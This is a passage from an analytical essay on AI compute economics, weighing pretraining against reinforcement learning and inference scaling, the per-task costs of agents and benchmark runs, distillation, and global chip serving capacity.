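That prediction appears to have come true. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after its largest training project so far. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said the company had pretrained on more than 100,000 GPUs for the first time (吕, 2026, *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a document for European regulators, states that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model, so OpenAI did not simply add reinforcement learning to an old one. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment".

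Public estimates of training compute are scarce for 2026 models, but the chip count allows a rough one for Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives a duration of 90 to 120 days, which comes to between 216 and 288 million GPU-hours. For a smaller OpenAI model, Epoch AI assumed that an Nvidia H100 chip runs at 30 percent of its peak speed, or about $2.1 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP per hour. At that rate, Astra took $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ to $6.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, seven to nine times the estimate for GPT-5. Newer chips than the H100 would raise the figure, and idle chips would lower it. The estimate also depends on a duration taken from a press report.

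Astra's larger pretraining run did not produce an unusual jump in capability. Astra scored 166 on the Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and the trend among reasoning models since o1 predicted 165.3 for its release date. OpenAI may have needed the larger run to stay on trend, or reinforcement learning might have been enough without it. Nobody outside the company can tell, but OpenAI evidently expected the larger run to be worthwhile.

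In OpenAI's evaluations, Astra needed less written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol on many tasks, 吕 reports. This suggests that training compute can also replace inference compute, although OpenAI may also have trained the model to write less. Astra still gains a good deal from longer computation. It scores 43 on the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis's index at low effort, 52 at medium and 57 at maximum.

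Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the GPUs, expects the next model to need 400,000 of them, Infobae reports, but he gave no date. The return to larger runs had started before Astra. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. The evidence therefore suggests that some companies paused pretraining growth mostly because post-training was cheaper and chips were short, rather than because pretraining had stopped producing returns. Without compute figures for comparable models, public data can't show whether those returns have shrunk.

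### Training or longer answers

If reinforcement learning made up for smaller pretraining runs, part of its effect may have come from longer answers. Toby Ord tried to measure how much of the effect did in his October 2025 essay *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. Ord, an Oxford philosopher, also wrote the Forethought essay on inference scaling and governance.

Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumes was its starting point. He plotted the reasoning model's score at several answer lengths against the number of output tokens on a logarithmic scale. The points lay close to a straight line, and the older model fell slightly below it. The vertical distance from the older model up to the line is the gain, in percentage points, at equal length. The rest of the improvement comes from longer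 answers, up to 30 times as long on the hardest MATH problems and more than 10 times on GPQA.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Reasoning models beat their base models even with thinking switched off, which some people cite as a reason to give training more credit. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI used that comparison to attribute about half of the gain to training and half to thinking. But they acknowledged that the model with thinking off still wrote about twice as much as its base model. On the MATH problems, the line rises by 28 points over a 30-fold increase in length, or about 19 points for each tenfold increase, so doubling the length adds nearly 6. With thinking off, the model should beat its base by about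 12 points, and half of that lead comes from writing more. The comparison therefore overstates what training adds at equal length.

The split still depends on the order in which one counts the two changes. Ord adds training first and length second, which credits length with any gain that requires both. In the reverse order, length would get much less credit, because a base model gains little from extra computation, as GPT-4o's small gain from voting on the AIME illustrates. Nobody has measured Claude 3.5 Sonnet with answers 30 times as long, so its score under those conditions is a guess, but most of the 28 points on MATH probably require both the training and the tokens. Ord's percentages are a good guide to how much of the improvement users must pay for again with every answer, but they don't measure how much the training contributed.

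The evidence is also narrow, since it comes from one pair of models from one company and three benchmarks in mathematics and science. Ord notes that if Anthropic improved the base model before training Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reinforcement learning accounts for even less of the gain at equal answer length. He held pretraining roughly constant, so his figures don't directly measure how much of it longer answers can replace.

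### How reinforcement learning scales

Ord has also argued that reinforcement learning gives poor returns as developers add compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarizes his argument and responds to it. He starts from OpenAI's two o1 charts, each of which seems to span about a 100-fold range of compute. Over that range, accuracy rises from about 20 to 80 percent with more inference and from about 33 to 66 percent with more reinforcement learning. The second slope is roughly half the first, so Ord concludes that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match 100 times as much inference. He found the later training curve for o3 and comparisons between o1, o3 and GPT-5 broadly consistent with this.

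The estimate depends on how one reads the charts. If accuracy rises by 33 points over two orders of magnitude, a 60-point rise takes about 3.6 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 4,300. Ord gets 10,000 by rounding the ratio of the slopes to one half. A chart without numbers on its compute axis isn't precise enough to show which figure is right.

Low returns to reinforcement learning did not matter much at first because it used so little compute. If it takes 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds only 9 percent to total training compute. The next tenfold increase adds 82 percent, and the one after that multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI may already have been near the stage where further scaling adds heavily to the total in mid-2025, since Epoch AI put Grok 4's reinforcement learning somewhere between 10 and 100 percent of its pretraining compute. Ord expects inference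 to be the main thing left to scale after that point.

Epoch AI replies that the data are thin and the methods have probably improved since o1 and o3. It cites an experiment in which a method called Scaled RL improved accuracy, for each tenfold increase in compute, at more than twice the rate of GRPO, the algorithm in DeepSeek's recipe. If the rate also doubled at the frontier, scaling reinforcement learning would improve accuracy as fast as scaling inference, and Ord's 10,000-fold increase would become 100-fold. But the experiment used far less compute than o1 or o3, so it shows only that the gain from extra compute depends on the method. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was cheap, and that much of the later effort went into fields the charts don't measure, outside mathematics and programming. It also disputes how long higher inference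 costs will remain a burden.

Epoch AI accepts that, on tasks a model can already solve with enough computation, adding inference often takes less compute than adding reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks that they could not do before with any amount of inference, including many of METR's long tasks, largely by teaching them to use longer outputs. Models are also quickly getting better at solving problems in a single pass, without writing anything down. Epoch AI thinks that reinforcement learning is not causing this improvement, and that it may require larger models. If so, neither reinforcement learning nor longer answers can fully replace pretraining.

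### The faster rise after April 2024

Overall progress did speed up around the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the best index scores from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the score rises by about 8 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. The two lines beat a single line in 90 percent of resampled datasets by one statistical criterion and in about 80 percent by a stricter one. Epoch AI did not compare the two lines with a smoothly accelerating curve.

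The date of the break fits poorly with the view that reasoning models caused the change. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, after the 90 percent interval for the break (March 2023 to 19 August 2024). However, the method requires the two lines to meet, so it can't represent a sudden jump and will instead place a bend somewhere before it.

A later analysis by Epoch AI fits one line to the best models with reasoning training, which rises 14 points a year, and another to the best models without it, which rises 6. When o1-preview came out in September 2024, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points higher. Extended backwards, the two lines cross about seven months earlier, in February 2024. A fit that requires the lines to meet could therefore put the break in spring 2024 even if nothing had changed until September.

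Epoch AI's later analysis treats every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the non-reasoning line ends in February 2025. The analysis therefore can't show whether non-reasoning models would have continued to gain only 6 points a year with the same money and attention.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests the finding on other measures. It fits eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checks how well each predicted later models' results. Progress accelerated on three of them: the index, METR's time horizons (the length of task a model can complete) and a combined mathematics score. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall, but several accelerating curves did nearly as well.

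The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It tests whether models can write machine-learning code in five attempts without outside tools. The result could be because that setting limits how much computation can help, or because developers had not focused reinforcement learning on it. The measure also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a break in the trend.

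The timing is good evidence that something in the new approach sped up progress on tasks with checkable answers. It can't show which part, because longer inference, more reinforcement learning and long chains of thought all arrived within a few months. It also can't show how large the speed-up was in absolute terms. *General capability*, an essay on how to measure AI progress, compares the index to IQ and argues that the distance between two scores depends on modelling assumptions. A gain of 15 points a year may therefore not be nearly twice as much real improvement as a gain of 8.

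Pairs of models from one family give a tighter comparison. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B on the same day, one trained for long reasoning and the other for direct answers. In Epoch AI's data, the reasoning version scored 144.8 and the other scored 139.0. The 5.7-point gap is about as much as the best non-reasoning models gained in a year. DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.6 points higher than DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from, although its estimated training compute was only about 18 percent higher. But two months after releasing R1, DeepSeek updated V3 without turning it into a reasoning model, and V3's score rose by 4 points. So some of the apparent effect of reasoning may come from better post-training in general.

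### More training compute at the same number of tokens

None of these comparisons varies training compute and answer length separately. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tried to separate their effects using published results in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. He wrote the analysis during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed a treaty limiting training compute, and wanted to know whether inference could undermine such limits.

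Ruiloba Portilla used scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis and training compute figures from Epoch AI, many of them estimates. He sorted results on GPQA Diamond, the 2025 AIME, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long documents into bands by training compute and number of output tokens, and averaged the ten best scores in each combination. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. When he grouped the models by half-year of release, newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens. The number of tokens at which scores peaked generally grew over time, but the returns to using more tokens diminished in every period.

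A model on a log-linear curve gains less from each additional token but never stops improving, so diminishing returns alone don't imply a limit. Ruiloba Portilla also reports that scores level off or fall beyond some number of tokens, which would be a real limit. But the points in each band come from different models, so a weak model that writes many tokens can pull the curve down at high token counts even if no model gets worse with more tokens. AISI's experiments on single models are therefore better evidence about where the gains stop.

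Ruiloba Portilla's most useful result is an estimate of how much extra training compute reduces the tokens needed at inference. To score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, models trained on about $10^{24}$ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens over the whole test, and models trained on about $10^{25}$ needed 111,300. He gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude and calls it consistent with the 2023 rule of thumb of one to two. But 1.6 million is 14.4 times 111,300, which is a difference of 1.16 orders of magnitude. A difference of 1.4 would be a factor of 25.

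The corrected factor of 14.4 is still measured in tokens, but the exchange rate should be measured in compute, and a smaller model uses less compute per token. If the larger models followed the Chinchilla recipe, they have about three times as many parameters, so the smaller models need only about 4.5 times as much inference compute (0.66 orders of magnitude), which is below the rule of thumb. The factor stays at 14.4 if the models differ only in the amount of training text, and falls to 1.4 if they were trained on the same text but the smaller ones have a tenth of the parameters. Ruiloba Portilla lists the difference in compute per token as a limitation but doesn't adjust for it.

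The bands add more uncertainty because each covers half an order of magnitude, so the two groups' training compute could differ by 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. For an exactly tenfold cut in training compute, the increase in tokens could be about 6 to 200 times. The models also differ in age and developer, and companies that can afford larger runs may have better data and methods.

Other evidence gives a figure similar to 14.4. Ruiloba Portilla reports that reasoning models matched ordinary models trained with ten times as much compute, and Ord found that a reasoning model needed 10 to 30 times as many tokens to get its full gains. Together they suggest that reasoning training plus 10 to 30 times as many tokens replaced about a tenfold increase in pretraining. The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates come largely from GPQA and competition mathematics, where inference helps most.

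### gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b

Two open-weight models in the data, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, can be compared without differences in age or developer, because OpenAI released both on the same day in August 2025. The larger took an estimated $4.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train and the smaller $5.5 \times 10^{23}$, a ratio of nine. Both use only a small part of their parameters for each token, 5.1 billion of 117 billion in the larger model and 3.6 billion of 21 billion in the smaller. A token from the larger model therefore takes only about 1.4 times as much compute, which gives the smaller model little advantage in compute per token.

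Ruiloba Portilla compared the models at low and high effort on a range of benchmarks. The larger model scored higher at every setting. He then calculated a slope for each model by dividing its gain in score by the increase in the logarithm of the tokens it used. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model's slope was 5.15 times as steep. On tau2-bench, which tests agents in customer-service conversations, the smaller model had the steeper slope. The larger model tended to have the steeper slope on benchmarks that Epoch AI rates harder, although the match was not exact.

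It is much harder to substitute extra tokens for a larger model when the larger model gains more from each tenfold increase in tokens. In a made-up example, a small model scores 20 at low effort and gains 4 points with every tenfold increase, while a large one starts at 25 and gains 20. The small model needs about 18 times its low-effort tokens to match the large one at low effort, and about 1.8 million times to match it once the large one uses ten times as many tokens. If the small model also gained 20 points per tenfold increase, it would need only about 18 times its low-effort tokens to match that higher score.

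In Ruiloba Portilla's results, the smaller model catches up on the easier benchmarks, where it gains at least as much per token as the larger model. Where the larger model gains more per token, extra tokens widen the gap, so inference depends on training compute instead of replacing it. These results contradict his conclusion that inference replaces training compute most effectively on harder and longer tasks. Snell and colleagues found the same pattern as in his results with PaLM 2, and so did AISI, which found that newer models gained more than older ones from large budgets.

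The gpt-oss evidence is too weak to determine the size of this effect. Each slope comes from just two points, and dividing one small gain by another can produce a large ratio by chance. On easy tests, the larger model's slope could also be flatter because its scores are already near the maximum. Epoch AI's index puts the two models at 140.7 and 136.8, with overlapping intervals. The difference is about three months of progress at the recent rate, which is modest for nine times the training compute.

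Developers meanwhile keep making models smaller relative to their training compute. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the number of parameters a model uses per token, relative to the Chinchilla optimum, has been falling by about 42 percent a year, while the amount of training text has risen relative to that optimum. Roberts and colleagues' scaling laws favor this shift for developers who expect to use a lot of inference. The shift can't continue indefinitely if Huang and colleagues, whose work Ruiloba Portilla cites, are right that a model below a certain size can't learn rare and complex tasks even with unlimited data, because common tasks take up its limited capacity. A developer who wanted those abilities would then need a larger model, since no number of extra tokens would recover them.

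## Cost records: what the extra computation costs and whether the cost lasts

Because a developer pays for training once but for inference on every task, wider use dilutes only the first cost. If training costs $F$, inference costs $c$ per task and the model does $n$ tasks, the average cost of a task is

$$\frac{F}{n} + c$$

A \$200 million training run adds 20 cents to the cost of each task if the model does a billion tasks, and 0.2 cents if it does 100 billion. If a developer lengthens answers instead of training a larger model, the added cost per task doesn't fall as the model does more tasks.

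The cost per task can still fall over time, because chips get cheaper, engineers find faster ways to run models, and newer models need fewer tokens for the same task. But if computation per task grows faster than these savings, longer answers may stop being an affordable replacement for larger training runs.

Outsiders mostly see prices, which include the seller's margin. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla guess that OpenAI runs its GPT models at a gross margin of about 50 percent, while Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, sells close to cost. A price can therefore fall because competition cut the margin, even if the computation has not changed.

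### What an hour of an agent's work costs

*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) asks how much it costs AI agents to complete the longer tasks in METR's time-horizon trend. The time horizons had by then grown exponentially for about seven years. Over the same period, the largest models had grown about 4,000-fold in parameters, and the number of tokens they generated per task had grown about 100,000-fold. If cost was rising faster than task length, the trend would show what agents can do regardless of cost, but would be little help in judging which tasks are worth paying them to do.

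Ord calculates an agent's hourly cost by dividing the money it spends on a task at its 50 percent time horizon by the hours a skilled person would need for that task. If $H(c)$ is the horizon an agent reaches with a budget of $c$, the hourly cost is $c/H(c)$.

METR's total spending can't be used for $c$, because METR runs each model until its results stop improving, and sometimes far longer. Ord instead used a chart, published with METR's evaluation of GPT-5, that plots several models' horizons against spending. He marked two points on each curve. The first is the "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest and 1 percent more spending extends the horizon by exactly 1 percent. The second is the saturation point, where extending the horizon by 1 percent takes 10 percent more spending. Ord acknowledges that the 10 percent cut-off is arbitrary.

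| Worker | Lowest hourly cost | Hourly cost on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | \$120 | about the same |
| o3 | \$40 | \$350 at 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | – | \$13 at 45 minutes, \$120 at 2 hours |
| Grok 4 | \$0.40 | \$13 where its plateau begins |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | \$0.40 | – |

In the GPT-5 row, a 45-minute task costs about \$10 and a two-hour task about \$240, so a task 2.7 times as long costs about 25 times as much. At that rate, doubling the length of a task makes it cost nearly ten times as much. An attempt by o3 at a 1.5-hour task costs about \$525, and half of the attempts fail. Even if someone can spot the failures for free, each success costs about \$1,050, compared with \$180 for the engineer.

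Across the models in the chart, longer horizons were associated with higher hourly costs at both marked points. Ord concluded that unsustainable growth in inference spending is driving part of METR's trend, and that practical use of agents will lag increasingly behind that trend.

The data offer only limited support for that conclusion. The chart covers a handful of models, and Ord compared cost with horizon length, not release date. He was also puzzled by how expensive OpenAI's models looked. METR had estimated their prices from o1's, so the true costs could be several times lower. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, a later exchange with readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, he described his result as "weak evidence of a noisy trend".

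In the same chart, however, the newer GPT-5 handled two-hour tasks at about a third of o3's hourly cost on 1.5-hour tasks. A newer model can therefore be expensive on the longest tasks it can handle and still be much cheaper than its predecessor on the longest tasks the predecessor could handle.

### Larger tasks or more spending on the same work

Cost per task can rise because agents do longer jobs or because they cost more relative to the human labor they replace, and only the second kind of increase is limited by human wages. Suppose an engineer charges \$120 an hour, an early agent does a one-hour job for \$10, and a later agent does an eight-hour job for \$80. Spending per task has risen eightfold, but the engineer would also charge eight times as much for the longer job, so the agent still costs a twelfth as much as the engineer. Spending can keep rising this way for as long as models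 get better at long jobs. If the later agent instead needs \$800 for the eight-hour job, it costs five sixths as much as the engineer, and another increase of that size would make the engineer cheaper.

The useful measure is therefore cost as a fraction of what a person would charge. A single model's cost usually rises roughly in proportion to task length up to some point, after which each extra hour of work takes disproportionately more computation. A new model that extends the proportional range completes longer tasks at the same fraction of human cost, whereas one that improves only with far more spending raises that fraction. AISI's fitted law describes roughly proportional growth, since the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task grew no faster than the time a person needs.

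Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, finds that cost relative to a human's, measured at each model's horizon, has not risen from one model to the next. It also finds that horizons still double about every three months when spending is capped at 1/32 of human cost, or \$3.75 per hour of work at Ord's rate of \$120 an hour. Spending a larger fraction of human cost therefore can't explain that trend. These findings answer Ord's extrapolation more directly than falling token prices do, because he was worried about cost relative to a human's. They don't change his observation that a model pushed to its limit costs far more per hour than the same model on shorter tasks.

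Ord's hourly cost leaves out the time people spend explaining a job and checking the result, and at a 50 percent success rate the checking may cost more than the tokens. The measure also relies on the assumption that a job twice as long is worth twice as much. A participant in the forum thread called this implausible and suggested that the value of more capable models may grow faster than the length of their tasks. If so, some buyers would accept a rising hourly cost.

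### One score on ARC-AGI-1

The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy. In December 2024 it tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on them. The foundation's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7 percent with 6 attempts at each puzzle, using about 335,000 tokens per puzzle, and 87.5 percent with 1,024 attempts, using 57 million tokens per puzzle.

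OpenAI was not yet selling o3, so ARC Prize had to guess a price per token, and it has changed the guess twice.

| Date of estimate | Basis | Cost per puzzle, 6 attempts | Cost per puzzle, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | first estimate | \$20 | \$3,400 |
| March 2025 | price of o1-pro | \$200 | about \$30,000 |
| December 2025 | price of o3-pro | \$26 | \$4,560 |

The computation behind each column is the same. When Ord (2025) first complained about the cost of o3, many people told him that the price would soon fall. In April he pointed out that it had risen tenfold. Sherwood News reported that ARC Prize had also removed the costlier result from its chart. The December repricing reversed most of that increase but left out one row of ARC Prize's table, for the smaller budget on a public set of puzzles, which still works out at about \$600 per million tokens, compared with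 \$80 everywhere else.

Even at the latest prices, the larger budget cost about \$453,000 more over 100 puzzles and produced about 12 more solutions, or about \$38,000 for each extra solution. ARC Prize had paid people roughly \$5 a puzzle.

Cheaper models then caught up. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75 percent at \$0.49 a puzzle in November 2025. The essay compares this with \$200 for o3, a 400-fold fall in eleven months. Using ARC Prize's current figure of \$26 for o3, the fall is about 53-fold. Gemini 3.1 Pro later reached 98 percent at \$0.52 a puzzle, about a tenth of what the human solvers had cost. Costs also fell at lower scores. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's o4-mini reached 21 percent for about five cents a puzzle, compared with about \$11 for o1-pro.

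By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed ten entries at 98.5 percent. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, had scored 87.5 percent. OpenAI's o3 had needed 57 million tokens per puzzle to reach the same score.

Some of this fall probably comes from training on puzzles like those in the test. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on three quarters of the benchmark's public training set, and every later developer could do the same or invent similar puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles in the same format, Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.4 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8 percent. The price of a given score on a well-known test can therefore fall much faster than the price of the ability the test was meant to measure.

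### Cheaper at a fixed score, dearer at the frontier

Epoch AI made a similar point in its reply to Ord. Every model in his data was among the best available when it came out, so he saw each capability only at its launch price. To reach about 27 percent on FrontierMath, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold over those eight months, or about fivefold a year. Overall, Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs \$50,000 when a model can first do it costs \$5,000 a year later and \$500 the year after.

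The most careful test of this estimate comes from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*. They recovered old token prices from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used on three benchmarks. This counts the long answers of reasoning models, which comparisons of token prices miss. They then kept the models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, and fitted the regression

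$$\log(\text{price}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{performance} + \beta_2 t$$

where performance is the score on a logit scale and $\beta_2$ gives the change in price over time $t$ at a fixed score.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price at a fixed score | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32 |

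The fall in price is well established on the two question-and-answer benchmarks, but the data for SWE-bench Verified, the only benchmark that involves agent work, include just 13 price points and are compatible with a price rise. Within GPQA, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell 1.7-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute the largest share of the price decline to algorithms, a category that includes better training data and model design. To separate their effect from that of competition and cheaper chips, they took the price trend among open-weight models, whose sellers have little room for a markup, and divided it by the yearly improvement in hardware prices. The remaining decline is about threefold a year.

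Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. GPQA's questions didn't get longer, so the increase there is more spending on the same work, which is Ord's concern without the complication of growing tasks. These rates are based on only seven record-holders on GPQA and five on each of the other benchmarks. Some starting costs were also very low. Among GPQA models that were ever on the price frontier, the median cost of running the entire test was \$0.08. A cost that starts at a few cents can multiply for several years before it becomes a burden, but some runs of SWE-bench Verified already cost thousands of dollars.

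The two trends together determine how long buyers have to wait. Suppose the launch price of the newest capability, relative to what the work is worth, rises by a factor $g$ each year, and the price of each capability then falls by a factor $f$ a year. Once launch prices exceed what the work is worth, every further year of frontier progress lengthens the wait by

$$\frac{\ln g}{\ln f} \text{ years}$$

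With $g = 3$ and $f = 10$, the wait grows by about six months a year. With $g = 18$ and $f = 5$, it grows by almost 22 months a year, and affordable models would fall behind quickly. If launch prices only keep pace with the value of the work, as Redwood's finding suggests for software tasks, then $g = 1$ and the wait doesn't grow. Ord and Epoch AI can therefore both be right about their own data. They disagree about $g$, for which the benchmark evidence is poor.

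*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a much slower fall. Zhu joined 21,024 listed prices to a scale of capability built from 4,605 benchmark scores, and estimated how the price per token changed at constant quality between January 2025 and July 2026. It fell by about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 10 to 59 percent. Following the same models from month to month gives a fall of only 7 percent, because sellers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale and instead release a better one at a similar price. Half of the total fall at constant quality came in February and September 2025, and there was no fall from January to July 2026.

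The gap between 40 percent and fivefold comes mostly from what each study counts. Gundlach and colleagues follow the cheapest way to reach a score, which suits a buyer who switches models whenever a better deal appears. Zhu's index covers every model on sale, including many that are poor value, and uses list prices without discounts. Zhu also found that six of the nine linking benchmarks the audit could test showed signs that newer models may have seen the questions in training. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models but slowed the estimated fall in price, by a wide margin under two of the three statistical treatments. The same doubt applies to any study that tracks the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score.

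Zhu's data "do not establish" a fall in the cost of a completed task, which is the cost that matters to someone buying longer answers. The test is weak because Zhu had to apply token counts from a single measurement in mid-2026 to earlier months, and the data cover only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier studied by Emberson and Roodman. According to Zhu, Emberson and Roodman estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. With disagreement this wide, any plan that assumes a fivefold yearly fall in the cost of agent work relies on a guess.

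### Turning an expensive answer into a cheap ability

Distillation is one reason costs at a fixed capability could fall so fast, because the developer pays for the heavy inference only once. The steps are:

1. Run a model for a long time, or many times, on problems with checkable answers.
2. Keep the attempts that a verifier accepts.
3. Train a new model on those attempts, perhaps after shortening the working.
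4. Use the new model on harder problems and repeat.

Suppose a model solves each of 100,000 problems with probability 1 percent per attempt, and the developer makes 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens at each. By the pass@k formula, the developer would get correct solutions to about 63,000 problems. The attempts would total $10^{11}$ tokens, or $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP for a trillion-parameter model, which is about 1/300 of the compute used in the GPT-4-class pretraining run. They would cost \$400,000 at Kimi K2.6's list price of \$4 per million output tokens. If training on the solutions raised the success rate on new problems to 50 percent, every later user would need about two attempts per problem instead of 100.

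The developer has then moved a cost from $c$ to $F$, where it can be spread over more uses. It is uncertain whether training carries over to problems outside the set, and we can't determine that from the arithmetic. Because the second step needs a verifier, mathematics and programming should get cheaper first, since answers there are easier to check.

DeepSeek's small R1 distillations are an openly documented example of using distillation to cut inference costs. They are cheaper to run because they have fewer parameters, but they were trained on R1's full working and so also learned to write at length. They are therefore evidence that developers distil large models into smaller ones, and weaker evidence that developers compress long reasoning into short reasoning.

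The evidence for compression at the frontier is indirect. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4, and the FrontierMath comparison shows a nearly ninefold drop in tokens at a fixed score. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that distillation may be why prices fell fastest at the highest scores. Ordinary reinforcement learning, better data or a larger model could also explain any of these changes. The only clean public record of compression is from a board game, in AlphaGo Zero.

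Distillation also has limits. Like Huang and colleagues, Epoch AI expects a minimum model size, in its case for strong general agent skills. It also says that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so part of the measured fall in cost may be an illusion. Still, cheap versions arrive quickly. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, slightly more than in late 2025.

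### How many tokens the world's chips can produce

Longer answers are limited by money and by how many tokens chips can produce per second. Emberson and Sevilla estimated that number for Nvidia's Blackwell GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. They assumed that all 3.4 million chips ran Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of which are active for each token.

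A chip handles a request in two stages. First it reads the whole input in parallel, at a speed limited by how fast it does arithmetic. Then it writes the output one token at a time, and for every token it must load the model's parameters and a record of the earlier text from memory. Moving this data takes longer than the arithmetic, but loading the parameters takes the same time for one user as for many, so providers serve large groups together. In the theoretical version of the estimate, a rack of 72 chips benefits from serving more users at once, up to about 870 when inputs are 8,000 tokens long and about 130 when they are 25,000 tokens long.

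Emberson and Sevilla then used 111 measured runs to correct this model, because real chips reach neither their full arithmetic speed nor their full memory speed.

| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Output tokens per second, all Blackwell chips |
|---|---|
| 8,000 (ordinary use) | 20 billion |
| 25,000 (typical coding agent) | 6 billion |
| 128,000 (long agent session) | 500 million |

Long inputs cut the chips' output by a factor of 40. Agents gain the most from large compute budgets, but they also have the longest inputs, so they use the chips least efficiently.

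Emberson and Sevilla find that this capacity is growing about 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size. Demand is harder to measure, but the number of tokens Google processes and one estimate of the total across all providers have both been growing about tenfold a year. As a separate check, Emberson and Sevilla estimated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple reportedly do, those engineers would use between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

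If demand grows tenfold a year and capacity grows 3.4-fold, the gap between them shrinks by a factor of about 2.9 a year. With capacity for coding agents starting at 6 billion tokens a second, the engineers alone would use up the Blackwell chips in five months to three years. Counting the world's other AI chips would delay this by less than a year. Emberson and Sevilla stress that the date is very uncertain, because their proxies mix large and small models and changing prices affect demand, though demand growing at that rate would overtake capacity from almost any starting point.

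Signs of a compute shortage had already appeared. Anthropic had cut usage quotas at peak hours, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* described developers complaining of rate limits while TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to \$56 billion in a year on expansion. Epoch AI estimates that frontier developers probably don't use most of the world's AI compute, so they could still take a larger share. But it also estimates that continued scaling would require the whole buildout to speed up when capital spending on AI is already near \$1 trillion a year.

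The growth rate of computing capacity limits how far a whole industry could replace training with inference. If every answer needed ten times the compute, with the number of tasks unchanged, the extra demand would absorb almost two years of capacity growth, and a hundredfold increase would absorb nearly four. More efficient models ease this limit considerably. Multiplying 3.4 by the threefold yearly saving that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms gives about ten times as many answers of a fixed quality each year, which roughly matches the growth rate of demand. Everyday uses may therefore stay cheap on smaller models while the largest models become more expensive, as Emberson and Sevilla expect. Ord, in the forum thread, predicts that limits on serving capacity and on what people can afford will push developers back towards pretraining, and then to a mixture of pretraining, reinforcement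 learning and inference.

A buyer can still get a lot of computation for one job. A billion output tokens equal between 0.05 and 2 seconds of the combined output of those Blackwell chips. They would cost about \$4,000 at Kimi K2.6's list price and \$30,000 at GPT-5.5's, excluding the charge for input.

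## Security tests at rising budgets: who can afford a dangerous capability

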